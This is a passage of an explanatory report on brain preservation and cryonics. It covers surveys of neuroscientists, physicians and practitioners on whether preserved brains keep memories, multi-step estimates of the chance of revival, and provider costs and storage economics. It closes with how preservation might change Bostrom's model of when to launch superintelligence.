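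Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of their synapses, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Fewer, 45.6%, agreed that a sufficiently advanced science could read a specific memory, such as a password or the way through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain and its molecules, and almost a third disagreed.

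Many of the doubters seem to think that reading a brain requires observing it at work. When the researchers asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of changing brain activity, and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. This objection to preservation is weaker than it looks, because patients whose brain activity stops when they are deeply cooled for surgery keep their long-term memories, so the activity must restart from something durable. Scientists might still need recordings to learn how structure produces behaviour, but they could perhaps record other people's brains instead.

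In the question closest to actual preservation, respondents estimated the chance that a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". They had to assume that the procedure had gone well and that the brain could stay in storage indefinitely. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median was not a typical answer. Respondents' estimates also correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses at what other neuroscientists would say, which suggests that people in both groups thought their colleagues agreed with them.

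Respondents who rated themselves as knowledgeable about memory or preservation gave much the same estimates as everyone else. The median estimate was 30% among engram researchers and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance.

These percentages are rough even as measures of opinion. Building an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memory behaviour would take far more information than decoding a few of its memories, yet the median for emulation without recordings from that animal was 40%, almost the same as for decoding. Many respondents may have been expressing a general attitude to the idea without thinking much about how demanding each question was.

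The survey also covered when someone would first emulate a member of three species. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are coarse because the survey's answer options jumped from 2095 to 2125 and from 2150 to 2200. Only about one respondent in ten gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. The forecasts predate the AI system PATHFINDER, which made proofreading a connectome much cheaper. Anyone who expects AI to take over much of the research also has reason to expect earlier dates.

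### What physicians expect

The same three researchers surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for verified health professionals. They recruited 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists and paid each $28 or $43. This time the invitation disclosed the subject, so interest in preservation could have influenced who took part.

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* describes a hypothetical elderly patient of sound mind who has asked for preservation. A team successfully completes the procedure within minutes of the patient's heart stopping. Imaging and biopsies then show intact structure down to the synapses, including the distribution of key molecules. Physicians gave a median probability of 25.5% that much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality was still there, so that revival might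 be technically possible even in the distant future.

On a looser question, 27.9% of respondents found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47.0% found it somewhat or very implausible.

The reported median of 72% among neurosurgeons in this survey deserves little weight. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* (2026) gives the figure without saying how many neurosurgeons there were. The researchers had capped neurosurgeons at 40, but the survey had only 184 specialists across nine listed specialties, an average of about 20 each. The paper puts the medians for the various specialties at roughly 20% to 30%. Zeleznikow-Johnston writes in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* (2026) that neurosurgeons were only "slightly more optimistic" and that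 the survey was too small to compare specialties reliably. A median of 72% does not fit that description, and may come from a handful of people or be a mistake.

Physicians were much more willing to help with preservation than to believe in it. A blood thinner such as heparin, given before death, makes the brain easier to perfuse. Doctors should be allowed to prescribe it to a dying patient for this reason, according to 70.7% of the physicians, while 11.7% disagreed. For patients having an assisted death, 68% would make preservation legal once the patient was dead, and 44.3% would let it start before the heart stopped. A majority, 58.1%, agreed that helping a terminally ill patient to get preserved could be compassionate care. Some of these doctors must have thought revival implausible, so their support is better evidence of respect for a dying patient's wishes than of confidence in the science.

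Physicians who knew more about preservation tended to give it better odds, although the correlation was weak (0.26). Zeleznikow-Johnston told the press that unfamiliarity might explain much of the hesitancy. But the paper gives another possible explanation, which is that doctors already interested in extending life may have read more about preservation.

### What these percentages measure

The 41% and 25.5% figures mainly concern whether an excellently preserved brain still contains the person's memories, so neither is an estimate of the chance that a preserved person will live again. They leave out the risks that the team arrives late or performs the procedure badly, that the storage fails, that nobody invents a method of revival, and that nobody uses it on this patient. Zeleznikow-Johnston's own summary obscures this distinction by describing the 25% as the probability of preservation "eventually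 enabling revival".

The physicians' paper compares its 25.5% with cardiopulmonary resuscitation outside hospital, after which about 22% of patients survive to admission. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. A bigger problem is that the 22% counts patients for whom everything up to admission went right, while the 25.5% covers only one step, in a case where the other steps before storage have gone well.

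The two figures are different groups' answers to roughly the same question, so multiplying them to get a chance of about 10% would count the same doubt twice.

People who work in preservation are far more confident. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 22 researchers, clinicians, managers and others in the field, out of 46 invited. Like the neuroscientists, most of them (81%) agreed that memory is stored mainly in connections and synaptic strengths. But 17 of the 21 who answered a further question said that a traceable connectome, checked in enough parts of the brain, would make them more than 95% confident that the person's identity and most long-term memories had survived. The neuroscientists, told to assume that the brain was well preserved, gave a median estimate of 41% for retaining *some* memories.

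Practitioners have probably thought about this question longer than anyone else, but people who found preservation hopeless would rarely choose to work in it, a selection effect that McKenzie and his co-authors acknowledge. The neuroscientists are therefore a better guide to scientific opinion, even though most had probably never considered the question before.

The three researchers who ran both surveys have a stake in the answers too. Andrew McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation. Emil Kendziorra is chief executive and part-owner of Tomorrow Bio, which preserves people. Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation, according to Gizmodo, and says he wants preservation to work. The preprint by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues discloses a grant for the neuroscientist survey from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association with Kendziorra on its board.

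There is no sign that the researchers distorted the answers. They published the questions and the raw data, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has invited sceptics to repeat the physician survey. Their interests may have had more influence on which questions they asked. A survey that assumes near-perfect preservation will produce higher estimates than one about a patient who dies overnight and is found by his family in the morning. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest a follow-up survey on more realistic cases, such as donated bodies, in which some decay is unavoidable.

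### Multiplying the steps

An estimate of the chance of revival has to multiply the chances of all the steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Here are two examples with made-up inputs:

| Step | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal preservation keeps enough information | 50% | 80% |
| This person's preservation comes close enough to the ideal | 50% | 80% |
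| The brain stays preserved for as long as necessary | 60% | 80% |
| Someone develops a method of revival | 50% | 80% |
| Someone uses it on this person | 60% | 80% |
| **All five** | **4.5%** | **33%** |

The cautious result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.045, or 4.5%, and the optimistic one is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%. The optimistic result is about seven times as high, although each of its inputs is less than twice its cautious counterpart. The surveys of neuroscientists and physicians are relevant only to the first row. Using the neuroscientists' 41% in that row lowers the cautious result to 3.7% and the optimistic one to 17%.

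People interested in cryonics have made such calculations for decades. The magazine *Cryonics* (May 1989) printed an equation with 13 factors, adapted from one by the chemical engineer Dale Warren and modelled on the formula astronomers use to estimate the number of alien civilisations. Because the factors are multiplied together, even 13 factors of 80% each give a result of only 5.5%.

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, collected several people's estimates in a spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*. One contributor, jimrandomh, listed seven risks. The table shows them beside the 22 practitioners' average risk estimates from 2025, which assumed that they, or someone they knew who had signed up, would die within a month.

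| What could go wrong | jimrandomh | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problem | Insurmountable obstacle 30% | Even ideal preservation is inadequate 38% |
| Damage or delay before preservation | Never frozen, or brain badly damaged first 15% | Death too far from the provider 36%; discovery too late 34%; earlier brain damage 27%; legal investigation 25%; damage while dying 22% |
| The provider | Mistakes by the company 10% | Poor procedure 35%; organisation fails during storage 33% |
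| The wider world | Collapse or extinction 25% | Extinction 32%; collapse 22% |
| Revival itself | Society refuses 20%; a ban 5% | Nobody develops a possible method 26% |
| Personal identity | You are not your brain 5% | Not on the list |

jimrandomh's figures give a 29% chance of avoiding all seven problems. Treating the practitioners' 11 risks in the same way gives 2%, but McKenzie and colleagues warn readers not to do this. The practitioners judged each problem as if everything else had worked, and several of the problems overlap. For example, a person who dies far from a provider may also not be found for hours.

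The six people in Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* disagreed even more. The most optimistic gave cryonics a 65% chance of success, while Kaufman gave it about 1 in 1,500. He found that he differed most from the others on whether the current process preserves everything it needs to. The most optimistic person saw no risk there.

For *Cryonics Chances* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson ran polls on eight steps and one on the total chance of success. Clark's *Fwd* (2024), an email that reproduces the original version of Hanson's post, includes most of the median answers. Respondents gave about a 31% chance that they would die in a way that let a team reach them in time, and about the same chance that the team would then arrive and freeze them competently. They gave an 8.5% chance that freezing saves enough information, a 28% chance that a civilisation advanced enough to revive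 them would arise, and a 19% chance that it would choose to do so. They were most pessimistic about storage, giving a 2.7% chance that an organisation would keep them frozen for long enough. They worried least about the quality of the new life and whether they would value it.

The figure for storage looks much too low. Over a century, it implies a yearly risk of loss of about 3.5%, whereas the practitioners' estimate of a 33% risk of organisational failure implies about 0.4%. An organisation with a 3.5% yearly risk would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting as long as Alcor has. However, Alcor's record is biased evidence because most early organisations failed.

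Hanson used the breakdown to argue for fixation. He reasoned that if fixed brains could be stored near room temperature in caskets or hidden containers, they would not depend on an organisation to keep them cold. He supposed that this would lower the chance of saving enough information from 8.5% to 5% but raise the chance of the brain lasting from 2.7% to 50%, an elevenfold gain overall. This is a good use of the method because it shows which improvement would help most. His inputs are doubtful, however, since nobody has shown that a fixed brain keeps its molecular detail for centuries without refrigeration.

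### How multiplication can mislead

Hanson's polls also provide a rare test of the method, because he asked respondents directly for the total as well as for each step. He first reported that the step estimates multiplied to 0.099%, close to the direct estimate of 0.063%. But the six medians above multiply to only about 0.001%, and in the current version of his post he puts the product at about one-sixtieth of the direct estimate.

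That gap shows that the same broad audience can seem to hold very different opinions depending on whether people estimate the overall chance directly or estimate each step separately. It does not show which number is right. The polls may have had different respondents, and multiplying the medians of widely scattered answers is crude. Anyone who quotes a very small product should at least check whether they would accept it as a direct estimate of the overall chance.

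Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and ends up with a total that is far too low. Yudkowsky applied the criticism to a forecast that listed six hurdles for Donald Trump, and also to Kaufman's estimate for cryonics. He argues, among other things, that forecasters forget to make each probability conditional on success at the earlier stages. Kaufman correctly replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had done this. For instance, his *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* explains that his figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business covers only futures in which society has not collapsed.

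Conditioning is the right answer in principle, but it is hard to do by intuition. Suppose that preservation is either basically sound or basically hopeless, and that the odds are even. If it is sound, each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, perhaps because good evidence attracts customers, money and better staff. If it is hopeless, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers each step separately will give it 50%, and will get a total of 3%. The true chance is

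0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295, or about 30%.

To get this figure by multiplying, the forecaster would have to give the first step 50%, the second 82% and each later step about 90%, because every success makes it more likely that preservation is sound. Few people would raise their later estimates that steeply. The example exaggerates how connected the steps are, since a war could destroy a perfectly preserved brain. But some connection is likely, so the cautious 4.5% is too low if its later estimates ignore the earlier successes.

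Splitting a step into smaller ones can also lower the estimate. Kaufman lists seven separate ways the last stages could fail. For example, nobody might want the information in the brain, extracting it or running a simulated person might cost too much, or a government might outlaw simulated people. A 10% risk for each of the seven would cut the chance of success by more than half. A forecaster who treated "revival by emulation" as a single step might have given it a lower risk of failure.

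Leaving steps out, by contrast, raises the estimate. The five-step examples leave out the question of whether the revived person would be the one who died. Of the 22 practitioners, 16 at least leaned towards thinking that an emulation of them would be genuine revival, and five leaned the other way. Philosophers are more divided. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% said that a person who went through a teletransporter would die, and 35% said that the person would survive. The examples also leave out the chance that the person wakes to a life they would not want. If each of these two risks were 20%, the optimistic total would fall from 33% to 21%.

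Anyone who rejects emulation has to rely on repair for the fourth step. The practitioners estimated each method's chance of being technically able to revive at least one of today's patients, assuming that technology had advanced as far as it ever could and the patients were still in storage. On average, they gave emulation 62%, molecular nanotechnology, which would rebuild the tissue almost atom by atom, 53%, and conventional cell repair, in which machines would scan and mend the tissue from inside the blood vessels, 23%. More than one method could work, so these percentages can't be added together, and a method that could revive at least one patient might fail for most.

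Some people estimate the overall chance directly instead of step by step, but their estimates often depend heavily on the conditions they attach. Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* reports a 2014 poll of a forum whose members discuss rationality and AI. Their most common estimate for an average person frozen at the time was 10%, assuming no global catastrophe destroyed civilisation first. Merkle's estimate is 85% or higher, but he assumes good preservation, a future that is not a dystopia, and working nanotechnology. Someone could agree with his 85% and still think that a typical patient has a 5% chance, because most of people's doubts are about whether those assumptions will hold.

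### Planned and delayed deaths

The second step in the five-step table, how close a real case comes to the ideal, varies most from person to person. In the cautious example it was 50%, and the total was 4.5%. For a planned death with a team waiting, 90% might be reasonable, which would raise the total to 8.1%. For someone whose preservation starts many hours after an unexpected death, 20% might be generous, and the total would be 1.8% even if every other step were as likely as in the example.

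The practitioners' answers suggest that planning to die near a provider would multiply the chance of success by between about 1.6 and 3. Such a plan largely removes three of the risks they rated, which are distance, late discovery and, where the law permits a quick release of the body, a legal investigation. If those risks were independent, a person without a plan would escape all three 32% of the time. If the risks tended to fall on the same people, the figure could be as high as 64%. The practitioners also had in mind people who had already signed up, while most people who die have made no arrangements.

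How much a delay in preservation lowers the chance of revival depends on how long the information in the brain lasts. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners when it would become impossible, even with future instruments, to trace at least 95% of a brain's synapses to their cells, assuming that cooling began within minutes. Most thought the chance of this would reach 50% between three hours and five days after the heart stopped, and the most common answers were around 12 to 24 hours. They judged only whether the structure would last, not whether preservative could still reach it.

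Someone who accepts Song's 12-minute limit would put the probability of the second step after a six-hour delay far below 20%. At 2%, the total would be 0.18%. The dispute over decay changes the estimate for a six-hour delay by a factor of ten, but hardly affects the estimate for a planned death.

The 90% figure for the planned case will remain a hope based on work in pigs and rats until researchers publish images of whole human brains preserved within minutes of death. Nectome had no human cases as of March 2026. Scheduling the death also does not remove the risk of a badly performed procedure, which the practitioners put at 35%.

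A single revival probability for everyone in storage must also account for how they died. If one in ten had a planned death and the other nine were preserved after a delay, the inputs above would give an average of 2.4%, much closer to the figure for delayed preservation than to the figure for planned deaths.

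## What preservation costs and how many people it could reach

Whether a revival chance of a few percent is worth having depends partly on its price. In 2026 providers charge between $28,000 and $250,000 for very different services. The table takes Sparks Brain Preservation's prices from its own price list, Nectome's from Harms's account, Alcor's and the Cryonics Institute's from CryoComparisons' *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*, and Tomorrow Bio's from *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, an essay from autumn 2025.

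| Provider | Price | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparks | $45,000 brain; $100,000 whole body | Fixation, the team's travel within the continental US, refrigerator or freezer storage |
| Nectome | $250,000 whole body | Fixation after an assisted death in Oregon, cryoprotectant, freezer storage |
| Alcor | $80,000 head; $220,000 whole body | Standby, transport, vitrification, liquid nitrogen storage |
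| Cryonics Institute | $28,000–$45,000 whole body | Cryonics procedure and storage, but no standby |
| Tomorrow Bio | €75,000 brain; €200,000 whole body | Standby, transport, cryonics procedure, storage in Switzerland |

Some providers also charge dues. A member who joins Alcor at 30 pays $450 a year, and Tomorrow Bio charges €50 a month, according to Fortune (2024). Many people pay for preservation with life insurance. Harms pays about $250 a year for a policy that will pay out $250,000 if he dies before 2042. Such policies are cheap because most holders outlive them. If Harms outlives his, he will need another way to pay for preservation in the years when he is most likely to die.

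The Cryonics Institute looks cheapest because its $28,000 price excludes standby, in which a team waits near a dying member. Members who want standby have to hire another company. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* adds a $48,000 standby plan and a $30,000 fee for carrying out the work, bringing the total to $106,000. That is more than Alcor charges to preserve a head, including standby.

Sparks was far cheaper in autumn 2025, when its founder, Jordan Sparks, paid for the procedure and storage. A member in the central United States paid $13,000 for the team's visit, plus $2,800 for each day of standby. The 2026 price probably better reflects the cost of providing the service. Long-term members pay $36,000.

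Nectome sold some preservations in advance for $100,000 in spring 2026. It also sold $20,000 cards that give a discount, which grows until it covers the whole price after ten years. Clients pay separately for their doctors, travel and funeral.

### Where the money goes

Alcor splits its $80,000 price for preserving a head into $30,000 for the procedure, $25,000 for a standby fund and $25,000 for the trust that pays for storage. Tomorrow Bio has described splitting its price for a brain into €60,000 for standby, initial treatment and transport, and €15,000 for storage.

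Standby is hard to price because nobody knows how long a patient will take to die. International Cryomedicine Experts, a company that serves Cryonics Institute members, charges $50,000 for a case with up to four days of waiting, and $2,750 for each further day. Two more weeks of waiting would add $38,500. Alcor's *Comprehensive Member Standby* says that the share set aside from each patient's fee is too small for many cases, so Alcor spread the risk across its members by adding $200 a year to their dues.

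Transport costs depend on distance. In 2025 Sparks charged members $2,800 for a case within 75 miles of its base in Salem, Oregon, and $13,600 for one on the East Coast. Alcor adds $10,000 for members outside the United States and Canada, and offers up to $10,000 to people who move near its headquarters in Arizona.

A planned death at the provider's building needs almost no standby and no emergency transport. Nectome is still the most expensive provider because it needs a large margin to cover its fixed costs. Harms guesses that the procedure will cost about $50,000 and the storage fund $30,000, leaving $170,000 per person for research, marketing, lawyers and profit. If the company's other costs are about $1.85 million a year, it would have to preserve 11 people a year to break even.

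### How many people providers have preserved

Alcor had 189 patients at the end of 2021, according to its own statistics, and over 250 by January 2026, an increase of about 15 a year. The Cryonics Institute had 264 in December 2024 (Cryonics Institute, 2024) and 276 about a year later. Tech.eu's *Not just science fiction* (2025) gives 20 for Tomorrow Bio, and its website, Tomorrow.bio, gave the same number in 2026. Sparks had preserved 21 people by April 2026. Together, these four organisations hold about 570 people.

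Alcor has around 1,500 members, the Cryonics Institute around 2,000 and Tomorrow Bio more than 1,000. Harms is almost certain that fewer than 50 people a year are preserved worldwide. About 62 million people die each year, so that would be fewer than one in a million.

### Storage in very large tanks

Storage is the cost that would fall most if preservation became common. Heat enters a tank through its surface, so the amount of liquid nitrogen that boils away depends on the tank's surface area, while the number of people it can hold depends on its volume. A spherical tank twice as wide has four times the surface area and eight times the volume, so with the same insulation it loses half as much nitrogen per person.

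*How to Cryopreserve Everyone* (Merkle, 2014) considers storing heads in tanks like those gas companies build for liquefied natural gas, which is kept at −162 °C. A spherical tank 60 metres across would hold 5.5 million heads spaced 30 centimetres apart. Merkle estimated from the prices of existing gas tanks that building one would cost $24 to $32 per head.

Running the tank would cost even less. Merkle calculated that a metre of good insulation would let in only about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, roughly the output of two domestic heaters, so replacing the lost nitrogen would cost less than a cent per head each year. Under his more cautious assumption that the tank would lose 0.05% of its contents a day, as modern gas tanks do, the nitrogen would cost about 35 cents per head each year, and maintenance might bring the total to $1. A fund of $50 per person, earning 2% a year after inflation, could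 pay that indefinitely.

*A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* divides the $17.3 million in Alcor's care trust in 2022 by 248 patients, which gives about $70,000 each. Spending 3% of the trust each year would provide about $2,100 per patient. Whole bodies account for much of that spending because each takes up as much room as about ten heads.

Merkle estimates that the procedure would cost $1,350. That includes $600 for three workers, $250 for ten bags of cryoprotectant solution, and $500 for surgical supplies, a room, dry ice and shipping. The workers would perfuse the brain near where the person died, using gravity instead of pumps. With storage, the total would be less than $1,500.

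The storage figure is fairly convincing because it rests on simple physics and the prices of real tanks. However, one accident could destroy 5.5 million people. The procedure figure is much weaker, and Merkle calls it a rough guess. In 2014 the ingredients for the ten bags alone cost Alcor about $1,500, six times what he allows. Paying three people $600 also works only if they know when the patient will die, so he assumes the law will let people schedule their deaths. He has one good precedent for cheap surgery at high volume, a hospital in Bangalore that performed complex heart operations for $1,800.

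### Mike Darwin's much higher estimate

*The cost of universal cryonics*, a forum post, estimated that preserving everyone would cost about $6,000 per person, excluding storage. It started from Alcor's 1990 costs and assumed that a large system could cut them steeply, mainly by reducing standby from 48 hours to two. Mike Darwin, the former Alcor president who had compiled those costs, replied that the real figure would be $500,000 to $750,000 per person in the West and perhaps half that in the developing world.

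Darwin based his estimate on emergency medicine. He added up the cost of an ambulance team answering a cardiac arrest, $5,000 for drugs and cooling on the way, the price of a heart bypass operation, and $25,000 for cryoprotectant, licences and extra time in the operating theatre, and got a total of between $170,000 and $250,000. He expected the rest of the money to go on regulation, lawsuits and protection against problems such as a heart stopping unnoticed. He also thought people would want the storage sites to be at least as secure as nuclear power stations, and that few would accept a handful of giant tanks for the whole planet.

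Darwin's estimate is more than 300 times Merkle's because it covers a different service. Merkle priced a short, scheduled procedure by workers with limited training, while Darwin wanted to reach everyone quickly, including people who collapse alone at home. Darwin is right that this would be very expensive, but one commenter pointed out that rich countries already pay for ambulances, so the whole cost should not be counted as part of preservation. The commenter also expected that a society that took preservation seriously would let people schedule their deaths, which would remove most of the need for standby. Darwin gave no calculation for regulation and security, which make up at least half of his total.

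For planned deaths, a good procedure probably costs somewhere between Harms's estimate and Merkle's. Harms guesses $50,000 for Nectome's procedure, but Nectome has had no human cases yet, so the cost could fall with practice. It would have to fall by more than 97% to match Merkle's estimate.

### The bill for everyone

Preserving everyone who dies at Sparks' standard price would cost

62 million × $45,000 ≈ $2.8 trillion a year.

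The world spends roughly $10 trillion a year on health care, so preserving everyone who dies would add more than a quarter to that spending. This estimate uses a price based on American wages and long flights, but most deaths occur in poorer countries. Local teams would cost less, though many countries would have to build the service from nothing.

| Cost per person | Yearly bill for 62 million people | Compared with world health spending |
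|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (Nectome's price, or Darwin's lowest figure for poor countries) | $15.5 trillion | 155% |
| $45,000 (Sparks) | $2.8 trillion | 28% |
| $10,000 (simple fixation, high estimate) | $620 billion | 6% |
| $3,000 (simple fixation, low estimate) | $186 billion | 2% |
| $1,500 (Merkle) | $93 billion | 1% |

The two middle estimates come from Andrew McKenzie. Sparks, then called Oregon Cryonics, offered to chemically fix a brain and keep it in preservative fluid for $1,000. McKenzie thought paying a local funeral director or pathologist to start the work would bring the total to between $3,000 and $10,000. An average American funeral then cost about $7,000, so a family that went without a coffin might have spent little extra.

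Storing fixed tissue can be inexpensive, even in a freezer. Harms calculates that a large, well-insulated building in Canada could keep 10,000 bodies cold for less than $10,000 a year in energy. An ordinary industrial freezer holding about 30 people would use about $100 of energy per person each year.

Simple fixation is cheap partly because nobody waits at the bedside, so a local pathologist might not reach the brain until the next day. Cutting the price from $45,000 to $3,000 would let the same money preserve 15 times as many people, but it would lead to fewer expected revivals if each person's chance of revival fell by more than a factor of 15. It could easily fall that far if Song is right about how fast a brain becomes untraceable. McKenzie is more optimistic about late cases, so the cheap method is much more attractive to him.

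### Preservation as a charity

McKenzie has argued that preservation may be among the best uses of charitable money. He measures the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, each worth one year in full health. The cost of each expected year is

C ÷ (p × Y),

where C is the cost of preserving one person, p is the chance that a person preserved at that cost is eventually revived, and Y is the number of healthy years they would then live.

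McKenzie supposes that preservation costs $10,000 and that a revived person would live 10,000 good years. With a 1% chance of revival, each expected year of life would cost $100. He compares this with a 2016 estimate that spending $3,500 on mosquito nets to prevent malaria buys 35 healthy years, which is also $100 per year. He uses the 1% only as an illustration. He says he has studied the subject for years and has "no idea" how people arrive at such probabilities.

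At $45,000 per person, the cost of an expected year varies enormously with the assumptions:

| Chance of revival once preserved | 40 more years | 1,400 more years | 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | $32,000 | $4,500 |
| 1% | $113,000 | $3,200 | $450 |
| 5% | $22,500 | $640 | $90 |
| 30% | $3,750 | $107 | $15 |

The middle column uses Bostrom's estimate of lifespan without ageing. With that lifespan, preservation would need a revival probability of about 32% to match the nets at $100 per year of life. If revived people lived 10,000 years, it would need only 4.5%. If revival added only the years of an ordinary retirement, preservation would be a poor use of charitable money at any probability in the table.

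McKenzie's comparison is biased toward preservation because it includes the benefits of future medicine for the revived person but assumes that a child saved from malaria lives an ordinary life. If people will one day live for 10,000 years, some children alive now may survive to benefit. Suppose that a child saved by a bed net has a 5% chance of this. The $3,500 then buys about 500 extra expected years, at $7 each. To do better, preservation would need a revival probability about 13 times the child's chance of reaching that future if it costs $45,000, or about three times if it costs $10,000. Preservation might meet this threshold if such medicine is more than a century away, because most of today's children will be dead by then. If it is only decades away, bed nets are much better value.

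Another objection is that a future society could create new people instead of reviving old ones. If that society could support only a limited number of people, each revived patient would take the place of a new person, and the world would gain no extra years of life. McKenzie replies that people are not interchangeable, because a death against someone's will harms that person and everyone who loved them. Many people would agree with him, but a donor who cares only about the total amount of good life in the future would have little reason to pay for preservation.

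According to one reply to McKenzie, which strengthens his case, preservation has so few customers that most of its cost is fixed, going to premises and to staff who spend much of their time waiting. Extra customers would therefore cost less than average to preserve, and might improve everyone's odds by making the organisations more stable.

McKenzie also argues, more persuasively, that donors should fund research. A study of how long fixation can be delayed might cost as much as a few dozen preservations. It could show whether the $3,000 method is worth offering to anyone, which would be useful to know even if it isn't.

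### Teams, sudden deaths and dementia

Even with enough money, staffing would limit how many people could be preserved. Preserving 1% of the people who die would mean 1,700 cases a day, more than 30 times as many as the world now handles in a year. Nectome had five staff when Harms visited in March 2026. Tomorrow Bio's European teams worked from Berlin and Zurich in 2025. At a Cryonics UK training event, a dozen people practised preparing a body in a Sheffield hotel, according to a journalist's report that Rowlands (2026) recommends in *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death*.

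Funeral directors might help carry out preservations, since embalming a body for an open-casket funeral is already similar to Nectome's procedure. They would need to learn to work faster and get the preservative to every part of the brain, but the world would not have to train a new profession.

People who die suddenly can't have a planned preservation, and neither can some of those who die slowly. Harms estimates that three quarters of Americans could in theory qualify for an assisted death, which requires a prognosis of less than six months, but he assumes that patients will seek out pessimistic doctors. A safer upper estimate is half, because about half of the people who die on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, die in hospice care, which requires the same prognosis.

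Far fewer people have an assisted death. Death with Dignity's *Media Kit 2026* (2026) lists 13 US states and the District of Columbia where it is legal. It accounts for about one in twenty deaths in Canada, where it is unusually common, and about one in a hundred in Oregon. Even if every one of those Canadians chose preservation, it would reach only about 5% of people who die in Canada. Oregon also accepts people from elsewhere, but a dying visitor has to travel there, find two willing doctors and usually wait 15 days between the first request and the prescription.

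Dementia excludes many of the people who might want preservation most. Assisted-dying laws in the United States require the patient to be mentally capable and close to death. By the time someone with Alzheimer's disease has six months to live, they have usually lost the ability to consent, and the disease has destroyed much of what preservation is supposed to save. According to the Alzheimer's Association (2026), American deaths from the disease rose 134% between 2000 and 2024, and it is now the fifth-leading cause of death among people aged 65 and over. One commenter on *The cost of universal cryonics*, whose father had Alzheimer's, said he would want preservation before the disease ran its course, but American law does not allow that.

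### Low demand

Most people who could afford preservation do not buy it. Harms puts the number of American millionaires at about 24 million. If 2% of them die each year, that is 480,000 deaths. Even if everyone preserved worldwide each year were an American millionaire, only about one in 10,000 of those millionaires who died would have chosen preservation.

Even cheap or free preservation has attracted few people. *Cryonics is free* describes a German group that stored brains without charge, so the total cost was no more than a normal funeral. Sparks preserved only 21 people, although for a time it charged nothing for the procedure or storage. Price alone cannot explain why the response was so small. Few people may have heard of these offers, and some who did may have distrusted a free service that had to last for centuries.

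Merkle concludes the opposite, that cost is probably the main limit on growth, because it was the main reason departing members gave in Alcor's exit interviews. The interviews are good evidence about people who had already decided they wanted preservation, but they provide little evidence about the millions who never considered joining.

Stated interest is much higher. McKenzie cites one survey in which about 6% of people had decided they wanted cryonics and another in which about 20% could imagine choosing preservation, but neither answer committed anyone to signing up. In a survey reported by the Cryonics Society, only about 55% of respondents had fully signed up, even though they were recruited largely from online cryonics communities. Paperwork and procrastination probably explain part of the gap between interest and signing up, and a hospital could reduce it by offering preservation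 as routinely as organ donation.

Newer methods might appeal to more people. In the comments on aurelia's launch post, one commenter predicted that allowing open-casket funerals would let Nectome grow to about 100 times the scale of cryonics. Another expected the market to grow by less than 100%, because requiring an assisted death would raise its own religious objections. The second commenter's caution seems justified, because families could already preserve only the head and hold a funeral with the ashes of the rest of the body.

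Song expects thousands of preservations a year within a few years. Harms, who wants the company to succeed, gives a 94% chance that this is far too optimistic, and a 75% chance that preservations will not reach that level by 2040. Even 6,000 a year would cover only about one in 10,000 deaths worldwide.

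## How preservation changes the calculation of when to launch advanced AI

If some of the people who die during a delay in advanced AI can be preserved and later revived, waiting becomes more attractive. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues in *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* (2026) that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if death were less certain. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence provides a model for estimating the size of this effect, although it doesn't include preservation.

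### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, and about 1,400 with it if it goes well. But the launch also carries a risk, x, of killing everyone at once. It raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

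In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom warned that it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation covers only average life expectancy, and many people would not risk their remaining 40 years for a small chance of 1,400. The highest risk worth taking also depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

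### Choosing when to launch

In the timing version, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Until the launch, they die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. The risk of catastrophe starts at x₀ and falls by a fixed fraction, g, each year, so a launch after t years carries a risk of x_t = x₀(1 − g)^t. Average life expectancy is then

E(t) = 40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − x_t) × 1,400.

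The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die during that year. They would have had an 80% chance of a long life without the delay, so their deaths lower the average chance of a long life by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months.

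The table gives the best delay for other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

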